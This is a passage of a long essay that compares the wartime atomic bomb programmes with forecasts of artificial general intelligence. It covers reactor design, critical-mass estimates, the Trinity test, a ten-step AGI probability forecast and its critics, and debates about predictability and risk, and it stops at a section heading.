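The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had bomb programmes during the war. Ord treats this as something of a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody designed. Historians can look at where each programme got stuck to judge which obstacles were serious, which they could only guess at from a single programme. The comparison is imperfect because allies shared results, spies stole them, and the countries differed in wealth and in how the war was going for them.

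Japan had about 100 researchers but little uranium. The table shows how the other four countries fared on the main ideas. Most of the information is from Ord, and the information on the British reactor test is from Reed.

| | United States | Britain | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons | Only when Britain explained, after two years | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
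| Thought of a plutonium bomb | May 1940 | Early 1941 | July 1940 | 1943, through spies |
| Reactor layout | Lattice, from July 1939 | Tested a uniform mixture, 1940 | Mostly layers; lattice in February 1945 | Uniform mixture, until spies' reports in 1943 |
| Graphite as a moderator | Used it | Rejected it in error | Rejected it | Measured it correctly but thought it needed enriched uranium |

The layout matters because uranium-238 is especially likely to absorb neutrons while they are slowing down. In a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, it absorbs too many for the reactor to run on natural uranium. Putting the uranium in separate lumps lets neutrons slow down in the moderator between them. Szilard worked out the best arrangement, a lattice of uranium spheres, within days of first thinking about the question in July 1939. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures, and concluded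 in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium (uranium with extra uranium-235), which seemed to put it out of reach. When spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, the physicists found the lattice almost at once. Germany's first lattice came very close to a chain reaction, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

The Americans also missed something simple. For two years they did not consider a fast-neutron bomb, and the British had to tell them why a slow-neutron bomb would fail.

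Graphite is the most disputed case. The usual story is that the German physicist Walther Bothe mistakenly measured too much neutron absorption in graphite in January 1941, which pushed Germany towards heavy water, which was very scarce. Ord calls this misjudgement a surprisingly important stumbling block in both Britain and Germany, and notes that people seldom repeat a measurement once they believe the answer. Soviet physicists published the correct result in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, but neither Britain nor Germany seems to have noticed.

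Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and concluded instead that the problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million make graphite unusable in a reactor. Bothe burned his graphite, measured the ash, and attributed any absorption the ash did not explain to carbon, not knowing that much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks of Bothe and was also puzzled by the missing boron. Szilard guessed that it had boiled off, but a physicist at the graphite manufacturer told him that this was unlikely.

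Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime figures with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite still absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite (7.7 against 4.1 millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron). A German colleague of Bothe's had put the limit for a working reactor at 7.8. The American advantage came from materials rather than better theory. A Pennsylvania company made coke, a residue of oil refining, from oil that contained unusually little boron. Two physicists found this coke in the winter of 1941–42, and the manufacturer then ran its furnaces hotter and washed the workers' clothes in boron-free soap. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the coke and one-third from the purification. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and needed what coke it had for steel.

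The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), also thought that Bothe's measurements were sound and that the impurities were too small for chemists to detect. Even so, Bothe's figure for pure carbon was more than double the true one. But on this account the serious obstacle was getting clean graphite, which Ord considered relatively easy, though it was so only for a country with the right oil.

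Building the bomb took money as well as ideas and materials. For three years, a small, badly run committee oversaw the American work. The British sent over a report explaining how a bomb could work, but the committee's head filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, discovered this on a visit and told people who could act on it. Roosevelt approved a large programme late in 1941. On 5 December, according to Reed, the German army told its uranium researchers that it could justify the work only if they were certain of a use for it in the foreseeable future. The two countries made these opposite decisions within weeks of each other, when neither had a working reactor.

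### Insight and grind

Ord divides what the bomb required roughly into insight and grind. Insight is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that comes from large amounts of money or less skilled labour. Most steps need some of both, but the distinction explains why the budget is a poor guide to difficulty. The science was hard, but all of it, theoretical and practical, took only 8 per cent of the cost, half at the Los Alamos laboratory and half on research elsewhere.

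The Manhattan Project needed skilled scientists, and money could not buy many more of them. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the project, and radar and other wartime work needed them too. No country could have trained many more first-rate physicists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. Hitler had driven many Jewish scientists out of Europe, which helped the American programme and damaged the German one.

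Ideas and hard work can sometimes replace each other. The wartime American engineers lacked a few ideas that would have made centrifuges work, so the project spent half its budget on two much less efficient kinds of plant and got its uranium anyway. The Soviet physicists lacked the idea of the lattice, which Szilard had worked out in a few days. Without it, their only way to a reactor was through isotope separation, which was the most expensive part of the American project and far beyond them at the time.

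Insights are also much easier to pass on than factories. The Americans got the idea of a fast-neutron bomb from a British explanation, and a spy's report was enough to correct Soviet reactor design. But the Soviet Union still had to find tens of tonnes of uranium before it could start its first reactor, which Reed notes was built to a stolen American design. The reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, about a year earlier than it would have without uranium captured in Germany.

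### The arithmetic of the diagram

The boxes in the diagram follow the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose a plan has five steps, all necessary, and each has an 80 per cent chance of success provided that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.33$$

or 33 per cent. Every step looks likely, and the plan will probably fail. Now suppose that there are three alternatives, any one of which is enough, and that each has a 50 per cent chance, independently of the others. The plan fails only if all three fail, so its chance of success is

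$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.875$$

or 87.5 per cent. No single alternative is better than a coin toss, and the plan will probably work.

The bomb combined the two patterns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the plutonium route had five uncertain steps (a moderator, a layout, a running reactor, chemical separation and implosion), each with an 80 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that the uranium route was certain apart from isotope separation, for which the Americans had three methods with a 50 per cent chance each. (This excludes thermal diffusion, which could not do the job alone.) Relying on plutonium gives a 33 per cent chance of success, and relying on uranium with a single method gives 50 per cent. Trying both routes and all three separation methods gives 1 − (0.125 × 0.67), or about 92 per cent. But if both routes also depend on a government commitment that has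 only a 50 per cent chance of happening, the figure drops to 46 per cent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 50. That is roughly why the years under the committee mattered so much.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the same underlying strength or weakness affects a programme's chance at every step, the programme is more likely to complete a chain of necessary steps than independence implies, and less likely to succeed with at least one of several alternatives. For example, if half of all programmes are strong, with a 95 per cent chance at each step, and half are weak, with a 65 per cent chance, the average is still 80 per cent, but the chance of getting through five steps rises from 33 to about 44 per cent. If each of three alternative methods has an 80 per cent chance in a strong programme and a 20 per cent chance in a weak one, the chance that at least one works falls from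 87.5 to 74 per cent.

Building in parallel also saved time. If each separation method took two years to try, a country that tried them in turn and was unlucky twice would need six years, while one that tried them all at once would need two. Barak (2023), in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, observes that the project pursued every approach whenever it had several to choose from, and saved time whenever it had to choose between saving time and saving money. The first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb were ready within three days of each other, so either route alone would have been enough. But nobody could have known that in 1942, and a country that relied only on centrifuges would have failed.

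### Ten steps to AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same multiplication to forecast AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They entered the paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 per cent. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. They set a high bar for "transformative AGI", which had to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less (they took this to mean $25 an hour) and be in large-scale use by 2043. They listed ten events that must all happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

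| Event by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier events |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
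| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The lowest figure, 16 per cent, comes from comparing computers with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, at least 100,000 times the median figure that Davidson cites. They also estimated that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain. They expected chips to improve at most a hundredfold in fifteen years, so software would have to make up the difference. The 40 per cent figure for fast learning is based largely on evidence from self-driving cars, which had been learning from slow and costly experience on real roads for more than a decade. The figure for war combines a 40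 per cent chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, where factories made nearly all advanced AI chips, with a 75 per cent chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2043.

The chance that the first five events all happen is about 1 per cent, and accounting for the five possible derailments reduces it to 0.4 per cent. Doubling each of the first five chances (up to a maximum of 100 per cent) and ignoring both regulation and AI-caused delay raises the result only to about 14 per cent.

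Critics replied that almost anything looks impossible if one lists enough steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection and gave an example. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that he had to survive six stages with a 50 per cent chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth is higher than 50 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that this kind of forecast can go wrong by using probabilities that ignore the earlier successes, or by leaving out other routes to the same outcome.

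They denied making the first error. They said their 46 per cent for chips and electricity was far higher than it would have been if they had not assumed that AGI was nearly in reach, and that they had raised the risks of war and regulation for the same reason. One critic objected that a shortfall in either algorithms or chips is often survivable, because better algorithms need fewer chips and cheaper chips can make up for clumsy algorithms. Requiring success on every count is like putting the chance that five random numbers add up to more than their average total at 1 in 32, because each must be above its own average. The true chance is about a half. Sanders answered that conditional probabilities deal with this, and the 16 per cent does allow for a trade-off between software and hardware. Still, the critic had a case that several of the ten items are matters of degree, but the list treats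 them as pass-or-fail.

Another critic objected to the war figure. If chip production has already grown massively, as the fifth event requires, much of it will presumably be outside Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer might have been thinking too much about the industry as it was in 2023.

The objection about omitted routes weakened the forecast more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that their steps were generic enough to cover any design of AGI, and that their only specific bet was on electronic chips. Yet their list contains five ways for progress to be derailed and none for it to recover, so it leaves out the side-by-side boxes in Ord's diagram. The critic who had questioned the war figure proposed three ways it could recover: an international race for AGI, an expensive early AGI that supplies scientific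 breakthroughs, and an economic boom that brings much more money into the field. If each has a 5 per cent chance of putting AGI back on schedule, the forecast rises from 0.4 to about 14 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it is still above 3 per cent. Those chances are invented, but a forecast that rises thirtyfold when someone adds three modest possibilities cannot support much confidence. Sanders accepted that including such scenarios was very reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

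Allyn-Feuer and Sanders further defended their method by pointing out that it gives 41 per cent for 2100, so it can produce high probabilities over longer periods. They also denied that 0.4 per cent was an especially confident forecast. They listed 22 ways the next twenty years could go, only two of which included transformative AGI, so a neutral starting point might be 9 per cent. But they admitted that somebody else could list two failures and twenty successes and start from 91 per cent. Choosing which futures to list raises the same reference class problem as choosing which past projects to compare.

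Sanders thought much of the disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. He and Allyn-Feuer expected little of this before AGI was cheap, because steam engines had helped mine the coal that fed more steam engines, and computers had helped design better computers, without an explosion of growth. AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies, which counts against their forecast so far. They also thought the number of people working on AI depended on willingness to spend, because there were plenty of clever people to hire. Robots and chip factories are a harder test of the critics' view, because they have to be built, and the two forecasters argued that physical construction takes time however intelligent the planner is.

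## What was thought possible before the Trinity test, and what the test settled

The ten events whose probabilities Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied reflect different kinds of doubt about AGI. People might never invent the algorithms, or AGI might work but cost far more than $25 an hour, or it might arrive at the right price but not until 2060. Someone with any of these doubts can say that AGI is not feasible. Physicists before 1945 talked about atomic energy just as loosely, and some of their statements look foolish now mainly because people have forgotten which question they were answering.

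### Four meanings of "feasible"

Calling a project feasible may mean that the laws of physics allow it, that it could be built with known methods, that somebody can afford it, or that it could be ready by a given date. For example, a tunnel from London to New York is physically possible, but nobody is going to pay for one.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected power from "the transformation of these atoms" was talking moonshine. He was referring to the method then known, firing particles at atoms, and he was right about it. Nearly all the particles missed, so the method used far more energy than it released. But Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper, was annoyed by it, and thought of the chain reaction within days. Rutherford kept repeating the claim until he died in 1937, a year before Hahn discovered fission.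 Ord mentions a suggestion that Rutherford was trying to put people off, because he had privately warned a War Office minister that nuclear energy might one day decide wars. If so, his public statements aren't good evidence of what he believed.

Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if you might die of it. A chain reaction required a splitting uranium nucleus to release enough neutrons to split more, and in April Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement showing that it does. According to Szilard, he and Fermi had both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unproven effect and Szilard by preparing for it. Ord has noticed the same misunderstanding between AI researchers,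 who think it conservative not to expect rapid progress, and safety specialists, who think it conservative to expect it.

Niels Bohr said in 1939 that an atomic bomb could never be built "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory", and when he later saw the Manhattan Project he joked that he had been right. He was right that the bomb needed heavy industry on an extraordinary scale, but he did not foresee that a rich country at war could pay for it fairly easily. At its peak the project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, 0.2 per cent of the workforce and 0.02 per cent of the land.

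Whether the project met its deadline depends on which deadline is meant. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. They built one before Germany did, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity, so the bomb came too late for the war against Germany.

AI raises these doubts in different proportions. In 1939 there was no natural example of a uranium bomb, but the human brain already exists, so few people now argue that physics forbids a machine that thinks as well as a person. Most disagreement about AGI is over methods, cost and timing.

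### Forty-four tons, or a pound or two

The cost of a uranium bomb was roughly the kilograms of uranium-235 it needed multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram from natural uranium. Ord points out that both numbers were extremely uncertain at first, which made their product even more uncertain. The required mass depended largely on physics, while the cost of separation depended on engineering.

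The critical mass is the smallest lump in which a chain reaction sustains itself. In anything smaller, too many neutrons escape through the surface. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons back in. Ord describes this as an estimate for uranium-235, but according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* it was for uranium in general. That fits the question Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, asked Peierls in February 1940, which was what would happen if they considered only the lighter isotope, uranium-235. They got about 600 grams, or, as Frisch later recalled, "something like a pound or two". They also estimated the size of the explosion and the cost of production, and reported their results in a secret memorandum to the British government. Their critical mass was lower than Perrin's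 partly because it was for uranium-235 alone.

The true figure is 46 kilograms, so Frisch and Peierls were too low by a factor of 77. To see why, it helps to look at the formula that Los Alamos used from 1943, which Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, reproduces. Leaving out a correction factor, the critical mass is proportional to

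$$\frac{1}{\rho^2\,[\sigma_f\,\sigma_t\,(\nu-1)]^{3/2}}$$

Here ρ is the density of the metal, and ν is the number of neutrons that each fission releases. One of those neutrons has to replace the one that caused the fission, so the formula uses ν − 1. The fission cross-section σ<sub>f</sub> measures how likely a passing neutron is to split a nucleus, and σ<sub>t</sub> measures the likelihood of nearly all collisions. If both cross-sections double, a neutron travels half as far between collisions, so the lump can be half as wide and have an eighth of the mass.

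Frisch and Peierls took the fission cross-section to be 10 barns (a barn is a unit physicists use for target area), when it is about 1.2. They seem to have relied on a Paris measurement that counted every kind of collision, not just fission. A better measurement by the American physicist Merle Tuve had been in print since 1939, in a paper they knew. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, saw that their number did not fit Tuve's and started new measurements in Liverpool. Physicists could correct this error by measuring the cross-section with a particle accelerator.

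| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee, which the British government set up after their memorandum | 9 kg most likely, 43 kg at worst |
| November 1941 | Committee of the US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at the first Los Alamos conference | 60 kg |
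| Modern value | | 46 kg |

The estimate had come within a third of the truth by 1943, though partly by luck. The Los Alamos physicists were using too high a fission cross-section and too low a number of neutrons, and the two errors roughly cancelled. (The constants that Oppenheimer listed actually give 77 kilograms. Chadwick suspects a slip in his arithmetic, for which he had a reputation.)

Every estimate in 1941 implied a bomb small enough for an aeroplane to carry. That October, James Chadwick told two American visitors that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99 per cent chance of an explosive reaction. The American committee called its own conclusion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". Both statements were reasonable, but nearly all the expense lay in meeting Chadwick's condition, and nobody had yet separated more than a trace of uranium-235.

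The MAUD Committee's report of July 1941 greatly underestimated the cost of uranium separation. It expected a plant that could supply ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. It expected each bomb to cost $1.4 million to produce, but by Ord's calculation the actual cost was about $97 million, some 70 times as much.

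That factor of 70 splits into two parts. The committee thought a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 51, so a factor of five comes from the amount of material. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from the cost of producing each kilogram. The American factories, which were making enough for about six bombs a year, also cost about 14 times what the committee had expected for each kilogram of yearly output. The factor of five is not all error, because the designers used more than twice the minimum their design required.

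Physicists reduced their largest error, the 77-fold one, to a small one within three years through laboratory measurements. The error about separation was still more than tenfold in 1941 and was hard to find without building the factories. Both errors made the bomb look cheaper than it was, which may have helped the project to start. If Frisch and Peierls had written 46 kilograms in their memorandum, their proposal might have sounded too much like Bohr's huge factory for anyone to act on it.

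### The Trinity test

By the summer of 1945 Los Alamos had two bomb designs, and it ran a full test of only one. The designers of the uranium bomb, Little Boy, had tested every component separately and checked the critical masses by experiment. A full test would also have used about two months' output of uranium-235. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr 2021) describes Little Boy as reliable but terribly inefficient, and close to a one-off. To threaten Japan with a series of bombs, the Army needed plutonium, and a plutonium bomb required implosion.

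Most of the scientists were unwilling to use an implosion bomb in war without testing it first. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test, gave two reasons. Going from theory and laboratory experiments to a working bomb was an enormous step, and a dud over Japan would have lost the advantage of surprise and might have given Japan a supply of plutonium. The scientists were worried enough about failure to order a 214-ton steel vessel, nicknamed Jumbo, to contain the plutonium if the ordinary explosives went off without starting a chain reaction. By March 1945 they had more plutonium and more confidence, and they left Jumbo unused half a mile from the test tower.

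Two days before the test, the laboratory set off a copy of the device without its plutonium, and the first readings suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, rechecked the data and concluded that the implosion would probably work. Kistiakowsky, whose division had made the explosives, bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that they would work.

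Forecasts of the yield, the explosion's energy in tons of TNT, varied widely. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the official best guess on 10 July was 4,000 tons, and the experimenters had planned for anything between 100 and 10,000. In the betting pool, Edward Teller chose 45,000 tons. Oppenheimer reputedly chose 200, though a column in Science Musings (1992) gives his bet as 300 and Bethe's as 8,000. Kistiakowsky bet on about 1,000 and later said, in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, that he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' yield calculations. Rabi won with 18,000, which he had to settle for because he arrived late and the low numbers were taken.

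The device exploded at about 5:30 a.m. on 16 July, after a delay for rain. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed him and, from the roughly two and a half metres they moved, estimated a yield of 10,000 tons. That was a lower bound, according to *Fermi at Trinity* (2021), and it was enough to declare the test a success. The first chemical analysis of the debris gave about 18,000 tons. The US government's official figure is 21,000, about four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted, according to OSTI. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021), by Los Alamos scientists, argues for 24,800, give or take 2,000.

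In September 2026, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon published a much lower figure in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*. They measured the radioactivity of four lumps of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand, and got 9,100 tons, give or take 4,500. They attribute this to the plutonium core alone, so they did not dispute the official total. An earlier model had put the core's share at 14,500 tons, with the rest coming from the natural uranium around it. Scientists are still revising the yield 81 years after the test, but no revision has cast doubt on whether the bomb worked.

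The test changed little for the uranium bomb, which the scientists were already sure would work. It showed that implosion worked, so the United States could have a plutonium bomb about every ten days instead of a uranium bomb every two months. A week later Oppenheimer still estimated a 12 per cent chance that the first plutonium bomb used in combat would perform below its best, and a 2 per cent chance that it would yield less than 1,000 tons of TNT.

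### What a first success tells everyone else

Ord calls the feasibility of atomic weapons a single bit of information and one of the most important secrets of the war. He compares a government's decision about spending on a weapon to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. A state that spent too little would lose the money and get no weapon, and before 1945 nobody knew how much was enough.

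Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would value a bomb at $10 billion and would have to spend $2 billion to find out whether it could build one. If it puts the chance of success at 10 per cent, the expected return is $1 billion, which is less than the cost, so it should not try. Once another country has set off a bomb, the chance rises to nearly 100 per cent and the expected return to nearly $10 billion. The government should now go ahead, even though its own engineers know no more about how to build a bomb than they did the day before.

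The Soviet Union behaved similarly. Stalin authorised a programme in 1942, after his spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, but kept it small while his army fought for survival. He expanded it enormously after Hiroshima. Barak, in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, notes that Stalin had known about the American project for years, yet seeing the bomb used still had a profound effect on him. The Americans' success apparently persuaded him much more than knowing that they were spending a fortune.

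For the German physicists, the news was also a clue to the science. The British were holding Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of Germany's uranium research, in a country house with several colleagues when they heard about Hiroshima. He didn't believe it. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained the two tons of uranium-235 he thought necessary. On 14 August he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with a correct theory of the bomb. Once he accepted that somebody had built one, the critical mass had to be small, and he could work backwards. (It is less clear what he had known before. He had given various figures over the years, from ten kilograms to several tons.)

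Knowing that another country has succeeded puts an upper limit on how hard a project can be, but doesn't show how to do it. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a rich country could build an atomic bomb in about three years of all-out effort for roughly $2 billion. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account that explained how it had separated uranium and made plutonium but left out implosion. The Soviet Union had all of this information and thousands of pages of stolen documents, but didn't test its first bomb until 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

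AI companies learn from each other's successes in a similar way, and anyone can try a rival's released model. But a new model proves only that its own abilities are possible. Hiroshima settled the Soviet leaders' question, while no AI model so far has settled whether AGI is possible, at least for people who doubted it before.

### What would be a Trinity test for AI?

A Trinity test for AI would need an outcome that sceptics and rivals could not dispute and that settled the question people disagree about. Tests that meet one of these conditions are easy to find.

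In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the oldest candidate for an AGI test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2025 researchers in San Diego ran five-minute conversations like this, and the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was prompted to play a particular character, as the human 73 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone concluded that AGI had arrived. The models of that year could keep up a short conversation but still failed at ordinary office work, so the test measured something narrower than people had supposed.

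Computer-checked mathematics comes closer to Trinity in one respect, because a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. AI has now solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These results show that a machine can do original mathematics at the highest level, which many people recently doubted, but not that it can run a clinical trial or manage a building site.

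An economic test would cover more. One possible standard is Davidson's definition of AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. But AI would meet this standard in one occupation after another rather than on a single day, and people would still be arguing about the remaining exceptions after AI had taken over most of the work.

The closest AI equivalent to a nuclear threshold would be AI that improves AI. A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Similarly, AI progress could feed itself if AI systems doing AI research produced improvements large enough to make the next round larger still. The start of this process would matter more than any benchmark score. It would be more like the start of Fermi's reactor in Chicago, which a passer-by would not have noticed, than like the Trinity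 test. There is no agreed way to measure how close AI is to this point, and limited chips, limited electricity and slow experiments might hold it back even if the software were good enough.

Fermi's test piles were partial successes too, but each result showed the physicists how far they still had to go, because they knew from theory that the reproduction factor had to reach 1. AI has had a long run of partial successes, in chess, Go, conversation, programming and mathematics, but researchers have no theory for working out which number matters or what value it has to reach.

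The nearest equivalent in AI is scaling laws. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as the model is trained with more compute, provided that the network and its training text are large enough. On that curve, ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's error from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

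But nobody wants a lower prediction error for its own sake. The error is an average over all kinds of text, so a fall of a few per cent could include a large improvement at arithmetic or none. In the same report, OpenAI described a task at which language models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Barak thinks that researchers can predict near-term progress on particular benchmarks fairly reliably, but that predicting further ahead, or working out what a benchmark score will mean in practice, is still highly problematic. Nobody can yet say that a given amount of compute would almost surely produce AGI, as James Chadwick could say in 1941 that enough of a certain metal would almost surely explode.

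### Did the bomb's makers really know what they were doing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks this difference is the main problem with the comparison. When someone remarked that the first nuclear weapons worked on the first attempt even though their makers could not do any experiments, Yudkowsky answered that they worked because their makers could predict analytically both the outcome and every step leading to it. He said that people building AGI have nothing close to this mastery and face a much harder problem. His worry is mostly about safety, but the argument also applies to feasibility, because developers who cannot calculate what a system will do also cannot calculate whether it will work.

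There is good evidence for his view of the physicists. Scientists in several countries worked out that plutonium should make a bomb before they had isolated any. Los Alamos had hardly any bomb material until late 1944, so most of the design work for both bombs relied on theory and on measured constants. The 1940 memorandum even contained a formula for the energy of the explosion:

$$E \approx f\,M\left(\frac{R_0}{\tau_0}\right)^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{R_0}{R_c}}-1\right)$$

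*M* and *R*<sub>0</sub> are the mass and radius of the uranium, *R*<sub>c</sub> is the critical radius, τ<sub>0</sub> is the time in which the number of neutrons grows about 2.7-fold, and *f* is a constant. Under this formula, a faster chain reaction gives a much bigger explosion, and uranium that is only just critical gives almost no explosion. Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, found that Bethe and Richard Feynman derived the same formula at Los Alamos in 1943, apparently without knowing of the earlier one, and that other physicists also reached it, with only the constant differing. They also note that Frisch and Peierls's estimate of 10,000 tons was within about a factor of two of the yields of both wartime bombs.

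That last agreement was mostly luck. The bomb Frisch and Peierls described, of about 5 kilograms, would not have exploded at all. Their theory was right but used a wrong constant, and it gave useful answers once other physicists had measured that constant. The best way to put Yudkowsky's point may be that AI developers can measure a great deal but have no formula that would turn better measurements into predictions of a system's abilities.

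Critics have rightly replied that the scientists did many experiments. They took apart four university accelerators and rebuilt them at Los Alamos to measure cross-sections, built dozens of test piles, and ran hundreds of implosion trials, and Trinity was itself an experiment. Calculations by hand and on punched-card machines helped the designers of the implosion bomb but were not the sole cause of its success, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021). Critics also rightly cite the betting pool on the yield, because people who could predict every step would not have spread their bets from a few hundred tons to 45,000. And in July 1944, as Carr recounts, Los Alamos had to give up its plutonium gun after measurements by the physicist Emilio Segrè confirmed that it would go off too early. The physicists could calculate a simple device well but not a complicated one, and their most expensive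 misjudgements were about factories.

The lack of a theory also makes a technology harder to forecast, but not necessarily harder to build. It widens the range of possible dates in both directions. According to Kokotajlo, inventors got aeroplanes to fly by practising with good engines, long before anyone fully understood how birds fly. Language models have improved enormously since 2020, although nobody could calculate their abilities beforehand. Yudkowsky could accept all this and would only worry more, because developers might then build AGI without knowing what it will do.

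Even good theory sometimes fails. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that Los Alamos expected to yield 5 million tons. It yielded three times that, because one isotope of lithium that the designers had assumed would do nothing contributed more energy than the isotope they were relying on. Ord cites this error in discussing a calculation that Los Alamos made before Trinity, about whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists correctly concluded that it could not, but they checked the answer in secret, without outside reviewers. Ord thinks a calculation with so much at stake should have had less than a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake.

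The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do a calculation of this sort before they release extremely powerful systems, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). His own attempt gave a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The wartime physicists could compare the energy burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose. There is no similar physics for AI, so Tegmark's figure depends heavily on his assumptions, and Barak warned in 2023 that numbers of this kind can look more scientific than they are. Trinity also ended the worry about the atmosphere, whereas developers learn much less from a harmless AI model about the more capable one they will build next.

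## The atomic bomb and the 2020 vaccines: comparing difficulty across eras

The atomic bomb cost the US government more than the COVID-19 vaccines did 75 years later, and it took longer once the government had committed to it. Whether these differences make the bomb the harder project, and whether AGI could be placed on the same scale, depends on what "harder" means.

The simplest comparison is by spending. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) converts wartime budgets at a rate that implies a dollar in the early 1940s was worth about $14 in 2020, which makes the bomb's $2 billion roughly $28 billion. By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* puts the total above $18 billion, and neither figure includes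 spending by companies or other governments. The gap is wider as a share of national output, which was about 0.4 per cent at the bomb's peak and under 0.1 per cent for the vaccines.

Judged by the knowledge required, however, the vaccine was much harder than the bomb for anyone starting from what was known in 1945. Nobody could have made a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine then at any price, because biologists did not yet know the structure of DNA or that messenger RNA existed. A country that wanted to copy the Hiroshima bomb today would find the physics in textbooks and could use centrifuges, which the wartime engineers failed to get working. The vaccine looks easy only because other people had already done the hard research by 2020.

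Comparing the bomb with the vaccines therefore means comparing where each project started as well as the work itself, and the starting points matter more.

### From genome to authorisation

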